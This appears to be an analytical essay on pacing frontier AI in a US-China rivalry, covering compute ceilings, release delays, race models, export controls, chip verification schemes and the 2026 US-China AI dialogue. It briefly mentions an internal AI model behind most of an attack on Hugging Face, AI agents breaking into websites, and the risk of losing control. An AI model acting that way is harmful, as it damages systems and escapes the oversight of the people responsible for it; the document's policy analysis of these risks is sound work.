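| Yearly growth of the largest Chinese run | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 5-fold | 1.0 year | 2.4 years |

If their training compute grew fivefold a year, Chinese developers would reach a ceiling of 10^26 in late 2027 and one of 10^27 in early 2029. A year after reaching the ceiling, they would be training with five times as much compute as American law allowed. Fivefold growth is an assumption, and the shortage of chips may well make it too high. But even with twofold growth, a fixed ceiling would eventually give Chinese developers the lead in training compute.

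A proportional cut is therefore safer than a permanent ceiling for someone who wants to slow down without losing the lead. A ceiling that expired after a year, or that rose when foreign training runs approached it, would also limit how much of the lead was lost. But it would loosen the limit on American developers just as the world's largest models were getting bigger, so it would delay larger American models without setting a lasting maximum.

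#### What the model leaves out

The figure of 3.25 months is consistent with a 12-fold yearly gain from more computing power and better algorithms together. Each halving sets progress back by only a little over two months if algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, and by six months if they don't improve at all.

The size of the American advantage in computing power is also uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one between the two countries, but only about 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart. With 12-fold yearly growth, a 3.5-fold advantage equals six months of growth, and a lab would lose all of it by giving up about 70% of its computing power. If the comparison between single labs is the right one, the first table overstates how much an American company can give up.

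The calculation also treats progress in algorithms as independent of computing power, but a lab with half as many chips would probably make discoveries more slowly. Chinese labs' progress would slow as well, because they would have fewer American discoveries to borrow.

The model also doesn't include any political response. Parrack discusses the possibility that China pools its chips in one national project while American companies can't pool theirs, which would shrink or reverse any single American lab's advantage.

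Parrack still thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its advantage lies more in its supply of chips than in its few months' lead in research. He would limit the computing power that labs use for research and development but let them keep running AI for customers. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, half of which China uses for research. The United States could match that half unit and have 8.5 units left to run AI systems, 17 times as much as China. He also argues that working carefully may not slow labs much, since accidents and abandoned releases have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

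This is a strong reply to the fear that a rival would gain economic or military power by catching up in research, but it does little to answer the fear that the first country to reach some critical capability would gain a lasting advantage, because 17 times as many copies of a weaker system might not make up for a better one.

### Holding back releases

A government could also let developers train at full speed but make them wait longer before releasing their models. A follower that learns from released models would then have to wait too. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis compares this approach with limits on inputs such as computing power.

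Suppose an American lab now finishes a model in January and releases it in March. A Chinese lab would match it by September if it could learn from the release, or in February or March of the next year if it had to work alone.

| American policy | Model finished | Model released | Chinese lab matches it | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | January | March | September | 8 months |
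| Hold the release for six more months | January | September | February or March | 13–14 months |
| Finish training six months later | July | September | February or March | 7–8 months |

Whether the American lab delays its release or trains more slowly, the public gets its model in September and the Chinese one about half a year later. If the lab only delays release, its actual lead is longer because it has had the model since January. If it trains more slowly, its lead stays close to its present length because the Chinese lab has also lost half a year of help.

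These dates assume that Chinese labs learn nothing about a model until its release. In practice they learn some things earlier, so the true gain from waiting would be smaller. ChinaTalk concludes only that longer delays would probably preserve the actual American lead and might widen it. It expects limits on inputs to erase much of the lead but not all of it. It therefore argues that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

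ChinaTalk adds that nobody knows what form pacing would take, and that its estimates of how much China gains by following rest on little evidence. Copying may also be hardest to stop in coding, which Chinese labs appear to have copied most and which is the skill most useful for cyberattacks and for building better AI. American labs now hide their models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering it fell from 54% to under 1%. But when a model works as a coding agent, developers can still see the actions it takes and check the code by running it.

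*America First*, an openly speculative commentary from August 2026, also argues that labs can slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. This limits how much the idea would improve safety. Delaying a release gives testers more time and keeps a dangerous tool from the public, but it does not slow the development of capabilities. Internal models can also do harm, and one was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

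Secrecy also makes it harder for both sides to slow down together. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. Pacing is then harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before the other can respond. A long release delay may therefore protect the American lead while giving Beijing more reason to be suspicious of what is happening inside American labs.

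### When rivalry makes developers less careful

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why competitors neglect safety. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

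A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the best team's precautions depend on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will hold back as long as

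s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

So the leader can afford a safety level of Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

Amodei's rule that the leader can slow down by no more than its lead corresponds to an enmity of e = 1, where safety equals the lead, Δ. A less hostile follower would rather see the leader succeed safely than take a large risk to win, so the leader can slow down for safety by more than its lead. The follower's enmity is the one that matters, which here means how Beijing would feel about an American success.

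Hostility (e) has a large effect on the average chance of disaster. When two teams have random capabilities, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and full information, the chance of disaster is 67% at e = 1 and 42% at e = 0.5. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the chance is 50% at e = 1 and zero at e = 0.5. Information raises the risk because a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions.

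Armstrong and colleagues find that secrecy can reduce the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint harder. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other afterwards, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting and can speed up when a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for two countries that will train many more models. Armstrong's model becomes more relevant if both sides think they are one step from a decisive system.

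The race could also distort how officials judge risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Armstrong's scale also helps to state the disagreement over whether a cap is worth the cost, this time with e as the American view of a Chinese success. Suppose a one-sided cap lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points and the chance that the United States succeeds first by 10. China's chance of succeeding first then rises by 15. The cap is worth it if

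15 × (1 − e) > 10, which means e < 1/3

With these invented figures, someone who thinks a Chinese success would be a third as bad as a disaster should be indifferent to the cap, and someone who thinks it would be half as bad should oppose it. People who agree about the technical risks can therefore disagree about the policy. The case for the cap also depends on it lowering the chance of disaster worldwide, which it might not do if Chinese developers reached dangerous systems first and took fewer precautions.

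Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries will shape its rules and norms. It also fears that an authoritarian government would use a lead in AI to entrench its power. That would be a serious harm even if it never resulted in war.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's case for the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in some capabilities and not others, by a little or a lot, and for weeks or for years. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

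The history of electricity offers some support for this doubt. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* cites research on electricity, which changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. If AI spreads in the same way, a rival with a few months' lead will gain little before others catch up. ChinAI concedes that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, but notes that organisations would still have to change how they work to benefit from AI that writes its own code.

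The objection to a cap therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves itself. If progress stays gradual, a temporary Chinese lead of a few months would matter for trade and intelligence but would probably not be decisive. If AI research became largely automated, a small lead might grow quickly, but the danger of losing control, which is the main reason for a cap, would also grow quickly.

### Whether export controls make a cap easier

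Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they can pace themselves. According to Kumari, he thinks tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access, and better protection of model weights, could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic has argued that a lead of one to two years would help avoid a close race and improve the prospects for safety talks with China. Raising Δ has this effect in Armstrong's model.

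The controls may also raise enmity, e. If they widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The leader's safety rises only if its lead grows by a larger proportion than the follower's enmity. Nobody can measure either quantity for the United States and China on this scale, so the model shows only that a wider lead is not enough by itself to make the leader safer.

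#### How the controls look from Beijing

Public comment in China suggests that the link between pacing and chip controls arouses suspicion. The state-linked newspaper Global Times quoted several experts in an article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished as *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). They said that the American companies that want to slow down and the officials who refuse are pursuing the same policy of containing China in different ways. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expected no company to slow down in practice: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for trade studies, blamed zero-sum thinking.

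Both outlets serve governments with an interest in presenting American policy this way, so the article is better evidence of Beijing's public line than of what Chinese officials privately believe. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also responded to the debate by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei asks for both a slowdown and measures to hold China back in the same essay, and a Chinese official can't easily tell which he cares about more.

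The controls could also make a later cap harder to enforce, because they push China to make its own chips, and a ceiling on training is easier to enforce while a few foreign companies supply the best ones. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). If Chinese manufacturers succeed, Washington will have lost most of its power to limit Chinese training by the time it wants an agreement.

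Export controls probably help if the United States slows down alone for a short time, since they limit what Chinese labs can do during the slowdown. They are more likely to hinder a shared cap, which needs China's consent. American negotiators could offer to ease some controls in return for a cap, but that would give up part of the lead that was supposed to make the cap safe.

#### How large a lead would be enough

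Zilan Qian doubts that any lead will make American officials comfortable with slowing down. On a visit to Washington, people told her the United States needed stricter controls so that it could get further ahead and then pace itself. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

She thinks the obstacle is anxiety more than measured capability. When benchmarks show China behind, critics of regulation can point to some other Chinese strength, such as talent, data, electricity or the popularity of its open models. In her view, policymakers who want to "get ahead first" can therefore always find a reason to wait. Many of these strengths are smaller than they look. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up about 1.1% of the text on the web, so labs in both countries train largely on the same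 mostly Western material.

Qian's objection is stronger against Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead than against his limit on pacing. The limit allows some slowing whatever the size of the lead, whereas seeking the largest possible lead never does. But her argument doesn't show that giving up some of the lead would be safe. A government can be too anxious about China and still be right that a long, fixed cap would let Chinese developers overtake.

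The delays in China could test her claim. If the lag grows to a year or more in 2027 and American officials still say that every month counts, the size of the lead was never their real reason for refusing to slow down. Officials could also commit in advance to the lead at which they would accept a cap and the lead at which they would lift it, but nobody Qian met in Washington could say what those numbers should be.

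## How a cap shared by rival states could be checked

Before trusting a shared cap, the United States and China would each have to know where the other's AI chips are, what they are doing, and whether any chips are undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as inspectors have to detect smaller amounts of computing. Inspectors can monitor a chip they know about, or switch it off if they have doubts. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

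*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari, rates the readiness of 20 methods on a four-step scale. A "currently deployable" method has a working system or prototype, and a "near-term" one needs engineering but no basic research. A method that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed and did not formally survey other experts. The ratings are based on published work, so secret projects may be further along.

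| Method | Readiness, according to Ansari | What the other side would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and trade records | Near-term; analysis of trade data deployable now | How many chips a country has and who owns them |
| Location checks | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D | Where the chips are, including any at military sites |
| Inspections | Deployable now | What is inside a site, and possibly how a developer trains its models |
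| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | How large a site is and how busy |
| Classifying work by power and network use | Deployable now with a cooperative owner; near-term with one who cheats | What kind of work the chips do |
| Records of training | Requires R&D | Parameters and training data, unless both sides use a trusted computer |
| Meters and off-switches in chips | Requires R&D | The amount of computing, but little about its content |

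### Counting and locating chips

A registry would give every AI chip an identity number and track it from the factory until its owner scrapped it. This is practical for new chips, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres.

Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but its survey of large data centres located only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips.

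Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. It therefore doesn't help much that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues also expect voluntary declarations to fail, because each government would assume the other was holding some chips back.

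A location check can confirm that a registered chip is where its owner claims. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s / 2 = 1,500 km

from the server. Network delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is. One study that Ansari cites proposes several dozen servers and puts the cost below $1 million over several years.

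Location checks can't find a chip that never responds, and they don't show what a chip is doing. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI recommends that new chips work only while they can confirm their location, which goes further than the proposed US Chip Security Act. Owners of older chips could decline to install the location software.

### Inspections, power and networks

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and compare the total with the registry. Scher and colleagues also propose that any training run between 10^22 FLOP and the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP should need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would check that the code used only approved methods, and the agreement's technical staff would have supervised access to all the training data. Inspectors couldn't take any data away, but they would still learn a great deal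 about how a rival builds its models.

Occasional inspections miss whatever happens between visits, and permanent inspectors are expensive. Military sites are an even bigger problem, because letting inspectors in may reveal secrets unrelated to AI, but keeping them out leaves those sites unchecked.

A state can use satellites to look for undeclared sites without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts continuously, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites of this size if nobody is hiding them. This detection threshold relies on a single analysis of satellite images, in which software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. If a government conceals its sites, however, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000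 H100s.

Electricity records could help check a cap, but the utility has to cooperate, and a cryptocurrency mine can have similar electricity demand to an AI data centre. There are also far more small sites than large ones to check. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s.

Software can use power and network measurements inside a declared data centre to distinguish AI training from other work. In tests it was right 95% of the time. Suppose it misclassifies 5% of each kind of job, and a country runs 10,000 permitted jobs that involve no training and 10 undeclared training runs. The software would flag 9 or 10 of the training runs and about 500 permitted jobs. Inspectors could use the flags to decide where to look, but a flag couldn't prove a violation. Nobody has systematically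 tested how well the software works when an owner disguises the work.

### Checking the computing itself

A developer can save snapshots of a model's parameters during training, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector then picks a stretch of the run, repeats it and checks that it leads from one snapshot to the next. If 1% of the stretches were false and inspectors repeated 100 chosen at random, their chance of catching at least one would be

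1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If inspectors repeated 300 stretches of training, the chance of detecting a false one would be about 95%. This assumes that repeating a false stretch always exposes it, which no existing method can guarantee. Inspectors need the parameters and the data to repeat a stretch, so researchers have proposed doing it on a neutral computer that both sides trust. The records also cover only declared training.

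Chips could instead count their own operations and stop when they had used up an allowance. One design spreads 10,000 security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add up to at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case and passes all the chip's data through it. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner.

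A meter would reveal much less than an inspector does. But if a chip needs permission to run, whoever grants permission can shut the chip down, and few governments would want a rival to have that power. Researchers have suggested requiring approval from several governments but have not worked out the details.

Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, since a state laboratory could alter a few chips but altering thousands would be impractical. The more serious risk is a back door added during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip, so the United States and China each have reason to distrust the other's meters.

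Meters would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A cap that took effect earlier would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and declarations.

### Why the ceiling depends on the size of unmonitored clusters

States can't monitor every computer, so an agreement between them has to exempt clusters below a certain size. If that size is too large, a developer can exceed the compute ceiling by running exempt chips for long enough. Scher and colleagues pair their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP with a limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together or have a faster connection than ordinary internet users do. The proposal also limits a cluster's combined memory, to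 make it harder to train a large model across many small clusters.

The table assumes 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 H100s | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
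| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |

With 16 H100s, a developer would need five years to reach Scher's ceiling, and the model would be badly outdated by then. If the agreement exempted clusters of 1,000 H100s, the same run would take a month. The limit of 16 works less well for Scher's separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, because a cluster of that size could reach the cap in six months.

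A strict ceiling is much harder to check than a loose one. A hidden site just large enough for satellites to spot would need eight years to exceed a ceiling of 10^27 operations, but only three days to exceed one of 10^24. To enforce the lower ceiling, governments would have to find clusters about 600 times smaller than those satellites reliably detect. They would depend on sales records, informants and whistleblowers.

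### How long such a regime could work

As algorithms improve, smaller clusters can produce the same capability. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The limit of 16 H100s would then have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to keep guarding against the same capability. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, it would fall below one H100 within two years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

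Under their draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change.

Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest Llama 3 model has 40 times as many parameters, and it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier. Mueller, a critic whom Ansari cites, argues that controlling AI compute would mean controlling all distributed computing, which he calls unrealistic at best. His argument goes too far while the largest runs still need big data centres, but it will become more convincing if distributed training catches up.

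The stock of chips is growing, and chips are spreading through legal sales and smuggling. Governments that expect a cap may build up secret reserves before it starts. Barnett considers the spread of hardware difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A dangerous model would be just as hard to eliminate. Training it might take 10,000 or more chips, but a few chips could run it, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

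In Ansari's two scenarios, governments lose the leverage to require special hardware by about 2032 or about 2036. In the earlier one, meters would become widespread too late to be much use. These dates are rough judgements, but they are a good reason to start developing the hardware before states agree to use it.

Barnett also wants governments to start locating chips now and to act against smuggling. They could encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. He would also keep chip production concentrated through export controls on chipmaking machines. A game-theory study that Ansari cites supports the worry that very strict controls speed up a rival's chipmaking. Whether or not they do, a shared cap would need inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

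The most drastic response is to restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose. They would ban work that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without restrictions their limit of 16 H100s would soon be too high. Monitoring researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett helped write this plan, so his support for it is not independent.

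### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Many proposals are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare a country's declared nuclear material with what they find, and use cameras, environmental samples and satellite images to look for anything missing. AI chips suit this approach in some ways, because inspectors can count them and few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He would let countries import advanced chips only if their AI rules passed international inspection.

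Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, but a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. Anyone with access to a model's file can also copy it, which isn't possible with uranium. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller quantities, a problem nuclear inspectors don't have. Nuclear controls also took decades to build, and the IAEA still depends on the consent of the countries it inspects.

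The nuclear precedent offers more hope that rival states would agree to be monitored. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. They did so because both feared the alternative, but neither the United States nor China yet seems to fear an AI race that much.

### What the US–China dialogue has agreed

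At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to tell the other.

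In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

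In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Chinese state media as reporting that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

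None of these announced commitments limits training or requires either country to declare its chips or admit inspectors. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The incident channel could still help build trust, and Scher and colleagues would begin with measures of that kind. Barnett suggests that the two governments also tell each other where their major data centres are. Sharing these locations would reveal more than exchanging testing methods, but much less than admitting a rival's inspectors.
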